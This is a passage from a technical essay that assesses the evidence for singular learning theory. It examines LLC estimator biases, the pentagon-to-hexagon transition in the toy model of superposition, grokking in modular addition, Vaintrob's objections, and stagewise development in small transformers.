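A direction adds 0.495 to the estimate when the pull of the loss, nβh, is 100 times as strong as the spring, 0.25 when the two are equal, and 0.045 when the spring is ten times stronger. With 500 examples and γ = 1, the two are equal when h is about 0.012. The spring therefore makes the estimator undercount directions with small positive h, which the exact LLC counts in full.

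This probably explains a result that Lakkapragada attributes to the theory. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree d, up to about 1,000, to 500 data points. A polynomial is a regular model with d + 1 coefficients, so its LLC should be (d + 1)/2. The estimates were lower, and they fell further when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval, because their difference would have infinitely many roots. This contradicts Lakkapragada's suggestion that restricting the inputs to an interval makes different polynomials behave identically, and so makes the model singular.

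A better explanation is that many coefficients barely affect the loss. On the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, x⁵⁰⁰ is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, so even a large change in its coefficient has almost no effect. The localizing term then outweighs the loss gradient, and the coefficient adds almost nothing to the estimate. The number of data points also limits the estimate. Changes to the polynomial can affect its values at 500 points in at most 500 independent ways, so the estimate cannot rise above 250, whereas the exact value for degree 1,000 is 500.5. Lakkapragada explained the result after the fact and mistook a limit of the measurement for a property of the model.

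The size and number of the sampler's steps also affect the estimated LLC. In the standard form of the sampler, the average squared distance in a direction reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−εκt) of its final value after t steps, where ε is the step size and κ = nβh + γ is the combined pull. Lakkapragada's step sizes ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments. The smallest was for autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. After the 2,000 steps in that experiment, the average squared distance in a direction with κ = 50 had reached only 63% of its final value. The estimated LLC rose almost perfectly linearly as the data filled more dimensions (R² = 0.998). No formula had implied this, so it is an unpredicted finding, and the short runs may have affected the slope.

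Poor sampler settings can produce negative LLC estimates, although an LLC cannot be negative. This happens when the sampler finds, on average, a lower loss than at its starting point. Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates for some highly degenerate solutions. They could correct these estimates by adapting the step size to each solution's degeneracy, but nobody knows the degeneracy in advance during training, so they kept one setting throughout. They maintain that the estimates still rank the solutions correctly.

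### When the 6-gon should overtake the 5-gon

The best-known figure in this research is the number of training examples at which a Bayesian posterior should switch between two solutions of a small network. Chen and colleagues calculated it for the toy model of superposition, an autoencoder that researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022. Their version takes six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, compresses them to two and is trained to reconstruct the original six. The network represents inputs as arrows in a plane. The two solutions are the 5-gon, in which five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the sixth input is not represented, and the 6-gon, in which six arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon.

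The LLCs follow from counting directions. The network has 18 parameters, two for each arrow and a bias for each input. Rotating the whole figure changes nothing, so the loss around the 6-gon rises in 17 directions and the LLC is 8.5. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary within limits, which removes three more directions and gives an LLC of 7. The loss is 0.06874 for the 5-gon and 0.04819 for the 6-gon. The two free energies are equal, to leading order, when the 6-gon's better fit makes up for its greater complexity:

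0.02055 n = 1.5 log n.

The solution is n ≈ 445. Chen and colleagues give about 600 and observed the switch between 600 and 700. The difference between 445 and 600 comes from a constant that the leading terms omit.

They derived this constant from the prior instead of estimating it from posterior samples. Their prior is a standard normal distribution, which gives less weight to parameters further from zero. The 6-gon has longer arrows and larger biases than the 5-gon, so the prior gives it less weight. Half the squared length of the parameter vector is 6.378 for the 6-gon and at least 3.624 for the 5-gon, a difference of 2.7535. Adding this difference to the right-hand side of the equation gives n ≈ 601.

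The result also depends on a factor of ½. Chen and colleagues define the probability of a data point as proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), but they list losses as squared errors without the ½. If the posterior uses the probability as they define it, only half of the loss difference enters the posterior.

| Terms included | Switch with the full squared error | Switch with the factor of ½ |
|---|---|---|
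| Prior constant only | 134 | 268 |
| Loss and LLC only | 445 | 1,010 |
| Loss, LLC and prior constant | 601 | 1,317 |

In the first row, only the prior constant offsets the loss difference. Chen and colleagues say they sampled using the probability with the ½. With the ½ included, the derived figure is about twice what they observed, and the paper's close match comes from leaving it out of the calculation. The match is still valid if their code also left it out.

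The calculation leaves out other constants of similar size. Each direction in which the loss rises contributes a Gaussian integral with a factor of √(2π). The 6-gon has three more such directions than the 5-gon, which lowers its free energy by 1.5 × log(2π), or about 2.76. This almost exactly cancels the prior constant and returns the figure to about 445, or 1,010 with the ½. Accounting for the steepness of the loss in each direction and the size of the region in which the unused arrow can move would change the figure again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are not well understood, and assume that the prior makes the leading contribution.

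The figure of 601 is therefore an undated derivation. The experimenters calculated it without posterior samples, using a prior they had chosen themselves. But they also had to decide which constants to keep, and reasonable choices give answers from 445 to 1,317. They published their choice together with the observed switch, so readers cannot tell whether the observation influenced it. The closeness of 601 to the observed range deserves little weight.

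The more robust prediction is that the posterior prefers the pentagon at first and switches to the hexagon after somewhere between a few hundred and somewhat more than a thousand examples. The experiment agrees with this prediction, which could have failed. A rule that penalised both solutions for all 18 parameters would assign them equal complexity. With the same prior constant, it would put the switch at 134 or 268 examples, well before the posterior changed. The posterior's late switch is therefore some evidence that the difference in LLC matters, but it isn't conclusive because of the omitted constants.

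Chen and colleagues also tested smaller versions of the network. With four inputs, the 4-gon has zero loss, and it dominated at every sample size, as predicted. With five inputs, the posterior switched from the 4-gon to the 5-gon, and a variant of the 4-gon with slightly lower loss never dominated, both as predicted.

The sampled range of n limits what these tests can show. Below 400 examples, Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the theory with the samples, because the posterior spreads far from the known solutions. At 4,000, the sampler mostly stayed near its starting points, so the measured proportions depended on those points. The sampler therefore failed at large n, where the free energy formula should be most accurate.

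None of this gives a number for ordinary training. Chen and colleagues trained networks by SGD on 1,000 examples. At that sample size the sampled posterior already favoured the 6-gon, but they never saw a network move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. They suggest that this move may have a low probability at each step. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis allows for Bayesian transitions that never occur in training.

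### A borrowed law for the speed of transitions

Lakkapragada tried to predict when a transition happens during training. The main test concerned grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time and then abruptly does well. Lakkapragada borrowed the form of the Arrhenius equation from chemistry and proposed that

time to grok ∝ exp(β ΔF),

where ΔF is the difference in free energy between the memorising and generalising networks and β is a constant that depends on the training settings.

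Singular learning theory does not imply this law. The free energy formula concerns which region the posterior prefers, but the time a network takes to reach that region depends on the path between regions. Similarly, the reaction rate in the Arrhenius equation depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, while the difference between the states determines only the final balance. Lakkapragada could not measure the barrier and leaves that to future work.

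In the first test, Lakkapragada trained 500 networks to add numbers modulo 53, where sums wrap round to zero at 53. Each network saw 40% of the possible sums, and 168 networks grokked. Among these, the logarithm of the time to grok fell as ΔF rose, though the points were widely scattered around the line. Lakkapragada counts the falling line as support, but the formula as written implies a rising line if β is positive. The sign of ΔF is also unclear, because its definition makes it positive when free energy falls, while Lakkapragada describes it as negative. With the sign unclear, a slope in either direction could be taken as support.

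The second test used 60 networks from the toy model of superposition. The line rose when Lakkapragada smoothed the loss curves before looking for transitions, and fell with a cruder method without smoothing. Lakkapragada reports both outcomes and calls the test inconclusive. A failure would have counted against the borrowed law, but not against Watanabe's theorem or the claim that SGD follows the posterior. For the same reason, a success would have given singular learning theory little support.

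### A closed formula for quadratic networks

The task of adding numbers modulo a prime p also provides a case in which the theory gives an LLC for a nonlinear network. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, by Ben Cullen and colleagues, derives it for quadratic networks, whose hidden neurons square their inputs. The network receives each of the two numbers as a list of p entries, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Every hidden neuron therefore has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four changes nothing, so 3p − 1 directions matter per neuron. With K hidden neurons, the formula for a network that has learned to generalise is

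λ = ½ K(3p − 1).

The formula assumes that the neurons are in general position, meaning that no special relations between them make further directions redundant. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the values in one of the paper's training experiments, λ is 80,896. For a regular model of the same size, λ would be half the number of weights, or 81,408, so by this formula the network is less than 1% simpler.

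The experiments tested how the LLC changes with the network's size. After training, the estimated LLC grew linearly with p and with K, as the formula requires. This is weaker evidence than a match to the value itself, because half the number of weights, 1.5pK, also grows linearly with both, and so would the output of an estimator that always missed the same fraction of the directions. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had already reported in 2023 that the LLC of networks that generalise on this task rises linearly with p. The formula does not use that observation, so the linearity is still an undated derivation, but the earlier report made it a safe one for p.

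The growth with width is more informative. Cullen and colleagues point out that if every wide network had contained the same small solution plus unused neurons, the LLC would have stayed constant as K increased. But the theory also allowed for that outcome. If only some neurons are distinct and active, the same argument applies with their number in place of K. Cullen and colleagues therefore call their formula a generic reference value that trained networks may fall below. A shortfall could refute the formula only if researchers first counted the active neurons directly from the weights. If they inferred the number from the measured LLC, the agreement would be a conditional fit.

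There are two reasons to expect an LLC below the 80,896 that the formula gives. First, trained networks often solve this task with regular wave patterns, a kind of special structure that general position rules out. Second, the data limit the LLC. For p = 53, there are 2,809 possible sums with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 values. If the LLC is half the number of directions that the data can distinguish, as the derivation assumes, it cannot exceed about 74,400. The formula gives a higher number because it counts combinations of weights that don't affect the output for any input of this form.

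In their main account of grokking, Cullen and colleagues propose that a network moves from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. Their formulas did not predict this fall. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorisation formula gives between 2,783 and 27,136, far below the 80,896 for generalisation, but the results are not comparable because the memorisation formula treats the incoming weights as frozen and counts only the outgoing ones. The evidence for the fall therefore comes from LLC estimates during training, which rose to a peak and then declined as accuracy on new sums improved.

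### Vaintrob's case against exact singularities

All these formulas describe an ideal loss with exact flat directions. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob calls the argument that the theory is mathematically correct "true but boring" for realistic models. Vaintrob accepts that Watanabe's theorem holds for a fixed network with enough data, but argues that the amount needed is usually unattainable and, in the worst case, grows exponentially with a power of the number of parameters.

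His other objection is that the flat directions must be exactly flat, apart from the built-in symmetries of the network. Suppose the loss is x² + 0.0001y², with both parameters between −1 and 1. The exact LLC is 1, because the loss rises in two directions. But if we count the settings with loss below some tolerance, y can take any value while the tolerance is above 0.0001, and the volume of these settings shrinks as if the LLC were ½. With n examples, the posterior concentrates on settings with loss below about 1/n, so it behaves as though the LLC were ½ until n reaches roughly 10,000. A very slight curve in a flat direction therefore changes the exact LLC without changing how the network learns from a realistic amount of data.

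The estimator partly avoids this problem because it is insensitive to gentle slopes, so it measures something closer to the effective value. Vaintrob therefore describes the estimated LLC as what physicists would call a heat capacity, which can reveal something about a network whether or not a singularity explains its value. He praises much of Timaeus's experimental work on these grounds but denies that it confirms singular learning theory. He also believes that in the cases of interest the estimate does not settle towards a fixed value in the way the theory requires.

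One of Vaintrob's two detailed examples is a large matrix that a network has to approximate as a product of two thinner ones. Whether singular learning theory gives the correct free energy depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches the input in different directions. If all but a few are exactly zero, the theory is correct once n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value. But Vaintrob says that in real networks most singular values roughly follow a power law, sᵢ = i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5.

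To apply the theory to such a matrix, a researcher has to choose a cut-off and treat the singular values below it as zero. With α = 0.4, the 100th singular value is 0.1585 and the 101st is 0.1579. No sample size n justifies a cut-off between them, because n would have to be much larger than 40 to keep the 100th and much smaller than 40 to treat the 101st as zero. Moving the cut-off doesn't help, because neighbouring values are always close together.

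With n examples, the posterior can distinguish singular values larger than roughly 1/√n. If the matrix is large enough, about 17 singular values exceed that threshold when n is 10, about 316 when n is 100 and about 5,600 when n is 1,000. The effective complexity therefore keeps growing with the data, whereas the free energy formula multiplies log n by a fixed coefficient. Vaintrob similarly concludes that the theory's prediction fails even to first order, but he doesn't give the full derivation. He also acknowledges that treating one weight matrix separately from the rest of a network is a sketchy approximation.

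The estimator did well on Lakkapragada's linear networks, which learned matrices of rank exactly r, so the remaining singular values were exactly zero. Vaintrob thinks real weight matrices don't meet this condition, so the validation may not carry over to them.

### The mean-field figure for modular addition

Vaintrob's other example is modular addition, for which he prefers a different theory, mean-field theory. It comes from physics, where it treats each particle as responding to the average effect of all the others. In a neural network, neurons take the place of particles. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) applied the theory to a quadratic network of the same basic kind that Cullen and colleagues later studied.

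The gap between the network's output and the correct answer determines the probability distribution of a single neuron's weights. Averaging over many neurons with that distribution gives the network's output, which in turn determines the gap. Rubin and colleagues solve these equations self-consistently, and the solution changes abruptly as the number of training examples increases. At first every neuron fluctuates around zero. Then some neurons specialise in a feature of the task while the others still fluctuate around zero. With more data, all of them specialise.

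For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues determine analytically where this transition happens. They also give a figure for a second task, in which the network learns a cubic function. The transition there depends on a single combination of settings,

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN),

where N is the number of neurons, d the number of inputs, σ² the variance of the noise and σₐ² the scale of the outgoing weights. For one version of the task, the transition comes at u ≈ 30.2. If the other settings stay the same, a network four times as wide therefore needs twice as many examples to reach it.

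*Mean field sequence* (2026), by Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan, describes the modular addition result as a complete statistical account of what each neuron learns, and says experiments have confirmed it very precisely. The result also predicts the fraction of the data at which the network moves from memorising to generalising. Rubin and colleagues published their calculations and experiments together, so here too the publication record does not show whether they derived the figures before measuring them.

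According to Vaintrob, the mean-field calculation also gives the leading term of the free energy, but no singularity controls that term. Each neuron's weights come from a fixed distribution, and the sum of many such neurons gives approximately the right answer. The coefficient that corresponds to the LLC is then a numerical integral. Vaintrob stresses that this coefficient is not rational, whereas every true LLC must be. This difference between the theories does not by itself give a test, because some rational number lies within the error of any measurement.

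In the mean-field account, each neuron contributes a fixed amount to the leading term, so the total grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The formula of Cullen and colleagues has the same property. Their finding that the LLC grows linearly with K therefore fits both theories equally well, and only the amount per neuron could distinguish them.

Mean-field theory also relies on bridging assumptions, since it is exact only for infinitely many neurons and a particular scaling of the weights. *generalization and infinite width* identifies this limit as the one with strong regularisation, which keeps weights small, and adds that changing the regularisation can itself move a network between memorising and generalising. Rubin and colleagues also replace sums over the training examples with averages over all possible data. This removes the gap between training and test performance that defines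 grokking, although they find the same changes in the neurons with finite datasets. They train with added noise until the network reaches equilibrium, so their experiments sample from the posterior and do not show whether ordinary SGD does the same.

The toy model of superposition offers some support for using the large-n formula at moderate n, since its posterior switched from the 5-gon to the 6-gon roughly where the formula allowed. Defenders of singular learning theory can also argue that physicists routinely use large-n formulas this way, and that experiments must show where they work. But success in the toy model is little reason to expect the formula to hold for the quadratic network with p = 53 and K = 1,024, where the omitted terms could matter far more. The toy model had 18 parameters and at least 600 examples, or more than 33 examples per parameter. The quadratic network has 162,816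 weights and at most 2,809 examples, or at least about 58 weights per example.

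## Stages in transformer training, conjectured in 2023 and reported since

Supporters of singular learning theory have drawn from it a loose expectation that networks should learn in stages, though the theory gives no figure for when a transformer should change during training. They wrote that expectation down before testing it on transformers. In July 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and two colleagues published *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a plan to understand networks by studying how their structure forms. Seven months later a group including Hoogland and Murfet reported stages in two transformers.

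### The conjecture of July 2023

Machine learning researchers use "phase transition" loosely, for almost any sudden change during training. In singular learning theory, the term means a Bayesian phase transition, in which the posterior jumps from one region of weight space to another. Hoogland, Murfet and their colleagues conjectured that most of the sudden changes already reported in training are phase transitions in this stricter sense.

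They conceded that phase transitions in the Bayesian posterior differ from transitions during training. Physics has no phase transitions for a single particle, and a training run resembles a single particle moving through weight space. They linked the two through the geometry of the loss, which shapes both the posterior and the path of SGD. They also adopted the working hypothesis that enough of a network's structure forms in transitions to make them a good way to organise research.

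They then listed four ways in which the agenda could fail.

| Way to fail | What researchers would find | What the list leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Too infrequent | Only a small fraction of the important structures form in transitions | Which structures are important, and what fraction is small |
| Too frequent | Some of the weights go through transitions almost constantly, and nobody can pick out the ones that matter | How many transitions are too many |
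| Too large | Many transitions involve most of the network | What share of the network counts as most |
| Too isolated | Structures form in transitions, but researchers cannot combine them into an account of the whole network | What such an account would have to achieve |

None of the four listed failures had a threshold to compare data against, so a researcher who found five transitions in a training run could not have used the list to decide whether that was too few or too many. All four also concern whether the agenda would be useful. The list omits the failure that would refute the conjecture itself, which is a sudden change in training with no Bayesian counterpart.

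The plan allowed six months for "sanity checks" on the toy model of superposition, then induction heads (a mechanism in transformers described below), then examples ranging from vision to code. At each transition, the researchers intended to sort the weights into those that describe the change, those that control it and those that play no part. After that, they expected to have a clear idea of whether the approach worked. Roughly on schedule, they wrote in *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a March 2024 post about the transformer results, that they now thought it was going to work. But nobody had written down what result would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

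### Opposing staircases

Before the work on transformers, Chen and colleagues trained the toy model by SGD and tracked both the loss and the estimated LLC. The LLC jumped up each time the loss dropped, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Based on this pattern, they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which states that every transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two regions.

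The hypothesis explains the toy model after the fact, but for networks trained after it was proposed, it predicts that a transition that lowers the loss should raise the LLC.

Even in the toy model, the support was incomplete. Chen and colleagues list eight kinds of transition, and the estimated LLC rose in all of them. They then asked whether the order of the free energies would reverse once they included the constants that matter when n is small. Six of the eight transitions probably have Bayesian antecedents. The analysis was inconclusive for the other two, which both lead from one variant of the 4-gon to another with fewer large negative biases.

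The starting points also made rising staircases likely. In one set of runs, Chen and colleagues started the network near a 4-gon, because starting at high loss would let them see more transitions. In the other, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at 100 examples, which still favours simple solutions that fit badly. A network starting there has much more room to gain complexity than to lose it.

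### Five stages in each of two transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) report the main evidence from transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million weights on ordinary text. They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on in-context linear regression. In each sequence, this second model receives pairs (x, y) related by a linear rule plus noise, and has to predict y for the next x. The rule, called the task, changes between sequences, so the model must infer it from the earlier pairs.

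Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at many points in training and treated each plateau, where it briefly stopped changing, as the boundary between two stages. This gave five stages each for the language model (LM) and the linear regression model (LR).

| Stage | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Learns bigrams, that is, predicts the next token from the current one alone |
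| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Starts to use token positions and learns common runs of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and begins to learn in context |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | None found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the task from the earlier pairs |
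| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Many scaling weights near the output fall to zero, and predictions for unusually large inputs get worse |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | From 320,000 | None found |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. It depends on a head in the first layer that links each token to the one before. Once the name "Dursley" has appeared in a text, a model with this circuit can complete the name when its first token appears again. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly when the July 2023 plan listed them as a test case. It was not yet known whether the LLC would change as they formed.

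Some of the stage boundaries identified with the LLC match changes in the model's behavior well. The language model came closest to pure bigram prediction around the first boundary, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. Deleting the model's information about token positions made almost no difference before that boundary but hurt its predictions after it. The LLC is a single number computed from the loss and contains nothing specific to token positions, so a plateau at that point is decent evidence that it marks a real change. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, every language model went through LM1 to LM4 and every regression model through all five stages. Cruder measures, the overall and maximum curvature of the loss, revealed only one of the four boundaries in the regression model.

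Other matches are looser. The regression model's predictions came closest to ignoring the earlier pairs just after LR1 had ended. Parts of the induction circuit began to connect during LM2, before the attention patterns changed. Hoogland and colleagues also fixed the boundaries first and then used many measures to search for changes that coincided with them. A small transformer changes in many ways at once, so such a search would probably find a change near a randomly placed boundary too. How strong the matches are as evidence depends on how much better the LLC's boundaries do than random ones.

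### Choices behind the boundaries

Estimated LLC curves are noisy, so Hoogland and colleagues smoothed them before calculating the slope against the logarithm of training time. They placed a boundary where the slope crossed zero, or came closest to zero within a set tolerance. They acknowledge that the result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the use of logarithmic time and the tolerance. Once a researcher has chosen these, the procedure requires no further judgement.

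The number of stages therefore depends partly on the settings. Even with fixed settings, LM5 divided into two further stages in three of the five seeds. With less smoothing and denser checkpoints, a researcher would find more plateaus, so a count of five cannot rule out the possibility, included in the 2023 list of failures, that transitions are too frequent or too infrequent.

The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings. Watanabe's formula multiplies the loss by n/log n, which would be many thousands here. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues replaced n with the batch size of 100, which gives a multiplier of about 22. They set the strength of the spring at about 100, so the spring outweighs the loss in every direction with curvature below roughly 5, and those directions count for less than half their proper value. The estimate is a reasonable index of how many fairly steep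 directions the loss has, but it may be far from the LLC in the theorem.

A more basic difficulty is that the LLC requires the network to be at a minimum of the loss, and a network partway through training is not at one. The March 2024 post calls its use of the LLC here a "slight sleight of hand". Its working hypothesis is that the network is at a critical point, where the slope of the loss is zero, for some subset of the data. The journal version instead suggests that the sampler may be measuring the LLC of some other function for which the current weights are a critical point. No one has turned either suggestion into a theorem, and Hoogland and colleagues say that one would not have expected the procedure to work at all.

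### Stages in which the LLC fell

The estimated LLC fell in LM3, LR3 and LR4. During LR3 and LR4 the regression model was still improving on typical sequences, so its loss and its estimated LLC fell together. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which Chen and colleagues had published four months before the transformer results, rules this out unless the constants in the free energy affect the outcome. This is the clearest case in this line of research of data going against an expectation published beforehand.

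The March 2024 post calls stages in which the LLC rises "type A" transitions, in which the network builds new structure. It calls stages in which the LLC falls "type B" transitions, in which the network discards information and finds a simpler way of doing equally well. Type B is a sensible description of LR3 and LR4, where many of the weights visibly stop mattering, but the researchers called the fall in LM3 mysterious. The scheme is a weak test of the theory because it counts both rises and falls as transitions, so any LLC curve with a few bends will fit.

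Hoogland and colleagues point out that a lower LLC at equal loss also lowers the free energy, which is consistent with the falls in LLC. But the posterior would then favor the lower-LLC solution at every sample size, so the transition in training has no corresponding Bayesian transition. The formula also doesn't explain why SGD took 40,000 steps to start simplifying, which depends on how SGD moves through weight space.

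A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the stages in which the LLC fell are not transitions, because Chen and colleagues defined a transition as a move from one critical point to another, and the March post concedes that the language model's gradients never come close to vanishing. But the same reasoning excludes the stages in which the LLC rose, so those stages would no longer support the hypothesis. Hoogland and colleagues leave the falling stages as an open problem and say that no existing theory of how networks develop, including the main rival discussed below, accounts for them.

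### How the wording changed

The research first appeared in February 2024 as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. According to the March post about it, stages exist in more realistic models, "which validates a major prediction of SLT". In a workshop version later that year, *Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues described "discrete developmental stages" and a crucial role for the geometry of the loss.

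The 2025 journal version is more cautious, and its title refers to degeneracy instead of in-context learning. Hoogland and colleagues now describe distinct periods of change in degeneracy that coincide with changes in structure and behaviour, and call this "suggestive evidence" of a link. They say that the stages only roughly coincided with these other changes, that future research should look for a causal connection, and that the two transformers are case studies whose results may not generalise.

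They also removed a second method from the 2024 version, which was to track the network's outputs with principal component analysis and look for turning points in the resulting curve. The March post included a hope that these turning points would lead to a better theory of stages, and a warning that a random walk produces similar curves. The researchers developed this material in a separate paper on regression transformers.

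### A solution that appears and then fades

That paper, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), by Liam Carroll and colleagues, uses the theory to explain a particular event. The experimenters draw each sequence's task from a fixed list of M tasks instead of inventing a new one. The network can then either perform ridge regression, which works for any task, or memorise the list and judge which of the M tasks best fits the pairs it has read. Memorising gives better predictions on the training tasks.

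The networks memorised when trained on few tasks and learned ridge regression when trained on many. With an intermediate number, they learned ridge regression first and later switched to memorisation. Researchers already knew that general abilities of this sort can fade, so the account by Carroll and colleagues is a later explanation of a known kind of event. Slides for the 2025 conference paper *Strategy Coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning*, by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, cite many studies, including one from 2023 by Singh and others, for the finding that in-context learning may be transient.

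This explanation is appealing because a single trade-off covers all three cases. Memorisation has the lower loss, but if it is also more complex, the posterior should concentrate on ridge regression until there are enough examples. With made-up differences of 0.01 in loss and 10 in LLC, the switch to memorisation comes at about 9,100 examples under the free energy formula. With more tasks, the memorised list becomes more complex and the general method becomes nearly as good. If the differences become 0.001 and 50, the switch moves to about 671,000 examples, and a training run might end before reaching it.

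The explanation requires the LLC of the memorising solution to grow with M, and Carroll and colleagues found that it did. The result could have been different, so it does more than restate the original observation. It is an undated derivation, but an easy test to pass, since almost any measure of complexity should be higher for a network that has memorised more tasks. A harder test would put the measured losses and LLCs into the formula and compare the implied order and spacing of the switches, across many values of M, with those seen in training. Carroll and colleagues draw a qualitative conclusion, arguing that loss and complexity play a leading role in training, much as they do for the posterior. Singh and colleagues have a rival explanation, in which the two strategies both compete and cooperate.

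In one of the two regression studies, the tasks came from a fixed list, and the network's shift to a more complex solution fitted the theory. In the other, Hoogland and colleagues gave a similar network new tasks throughout training. That network became simpler over 280,000 steps, which the theory did not explain.

Timaeus reports that the LLC also divided the training of transformers that sort lists into distinct stages, which matched changes in the network's behaviour and in the organisation of its circuits. As before, researchers inferred changes from plateaus in the LLC and then identified them by other means.

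### Stages without singular learning theory

Stagewise learning was observed long before this research. The March 2024 post says that researchers have seen it in simple networks for decades, and cites 1989 work by Baldi and Hornik. The best-developed explanation is saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which a network trained by gradient descent stays for a while near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat, then moves in a direction that lowers the loss and quickly approaches the next saddle.

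A two-layer linear network shows how this works. Suppose the data contain several independent patterns. Let s be the strength of one pattern and a the strength that the network has learned so far. If both layers start out small and equal, gradient descent gives

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Learning is slow while a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. Starting from a = 0.001, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 4 by time 1.04 and a pattern of strength 1 by time 3.45. Between about 1.3 and 2.3, it has nearly finished learning the first pattern and barely begun the second, so the loss hardly falls. The equation therefore produces plateaus and sudden drops in the loss without using a posterior or the LLC.

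Each newly learned pattern also raises the rank of the network's overall matrix by one, and in linear networks the LLC generally rises with the rank. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics therefore also implies that the loss falls in steps while the LLC rises in steps. Chen and colleagues discuss this literature at length and present singular learning theory as a possible foundation for it. If it is, these steps are not evidence for one account over the other.

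Other researchers have since extended such explanations to networks much more like those Hoogland and colleagues studied. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) solves the training equations for a simplified transformer that learns in-context regression. Learning splits into separate processes, one for each principal direction of variation in the inputs, and these produce distinct stages in which the loss levels off and then drops sharply.

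In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied transformers that learn from text-like data to predict each token from the n − 1 before it. They proved that simpler solutions, which use fewer of those tokens, are almost stationary points of the loss, where the slope vanishes in the limit of long sequences and large weights. A network can therefore stay near a bigram solution before it learns longer patterns. Hoogland and colleagues saw the same order in LM1 and LM2.

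Rival theories can also give numerical estimates. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports that GPT-2-style transformers learned an artificial grammar in clear steps. Building on earlier work by Cagnetta and colleagues, it estimates the loss at each step by counting how many final tokens remain compatible with what the network has learned. If a phrase could have two parts or three, the ambiguity adds about (1 − f) ln 2 nats to the loss, where f is a setting of the grammar, or 0.52 nats when f = 0.25. Singular learning theory gives no comparable figure for any of the ten stages in the two transformers.

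Critics have suggested an even simpler explanation for the language model's stages, which is that some abilities depend on others. The model cannot learn most sequences of three or four tokens until it uses positions, and an induction head cannot work until a previous-token head exists. Researchers who were not looking for geometry have also found staged learning. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025), a transformer with about 2 million weights learned the hidden rules of an artificial puzzle in stages, from coarse to fine.

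### What Timaeus counts as verified

In its review of 2024, Timaeus says that its papers "verify key predictions of Singular Learning Theory". It names three: networks learn in stages, the stages correspond to structures in the training data, and researchers can find them by probing the local geometry of the loss. Timaeus adds that it had hypothesised the stages in its original post.

The first prediction was on record in advance, but it was very likely to succeed because many people had already seen staged learning and several theories imply it. The second draws little on Watanabe's theorem, which does not specify what any region of weight space will compute. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the counting argument for grammars connect stages to the data much more directly.

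The third has the best claim to be both dated and distinctive. The July 2023 document identified the learning coefficient as a quantity that could detect transitions in training, and included a plan to try it on induction heads. The LLC did detect their formation, along with an earlier change that was not visible in the loss curve. But this mainly shows that the LLC works as a measuring tool. A count of the directions in parameter space that affect the loss might well change when a network reorganises, whether or not SGD approximates the posterior. Hoogland and colleagues mention that two other complexity measures, unconnected to the free energy formula, spiked when a different language model began to represent syntax.

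| Claim | Earliest record | Also expected on other grounds? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers learn in stages | July 2023 | Yes, from earlier experiments and saddle-to-saddle dynamics | Dated prediction that was easy to satisfy |
| The LLC can reveal the stages | July 2023, with no criterion for success | Partly, since other complexity measures respond to such changes | Dated prediction in outline; the exact boundaries are a conditional fit |
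| The LLC rises when a transition lowers the loss | October 2023, after the toy model showed it | Yes, from saddle-to-saddle dynamics | Dated prediction for transformers, which LR3 and LR4 contradict if they count as transitions |
| Bigrams come first, then longer runs, then induction heads | None from the theory | Yes, from the analysis of n-grams and from earlier experiments | Unpredicted finding |
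| Ridge regression gives way to memorisation because of a trade-off with complexity | Published with the LLC measurements | The fading itself was known | Later explanation, with one undated derivation about the LLC |

### From Bayes to SGD and back

None of these transformer results tests the July 2023 conjecture directly. A direct test would need evidence that the posterior of the same transformer moves between the same solutions as the number of examples grows. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at many sample sizes, but for an 18-parameter network. For the transformers, researchers estimated the LLC around points on a single training path, which describes the neighbourhood of each point but doesn't show in which neighbourhood the posterior would concentrate.

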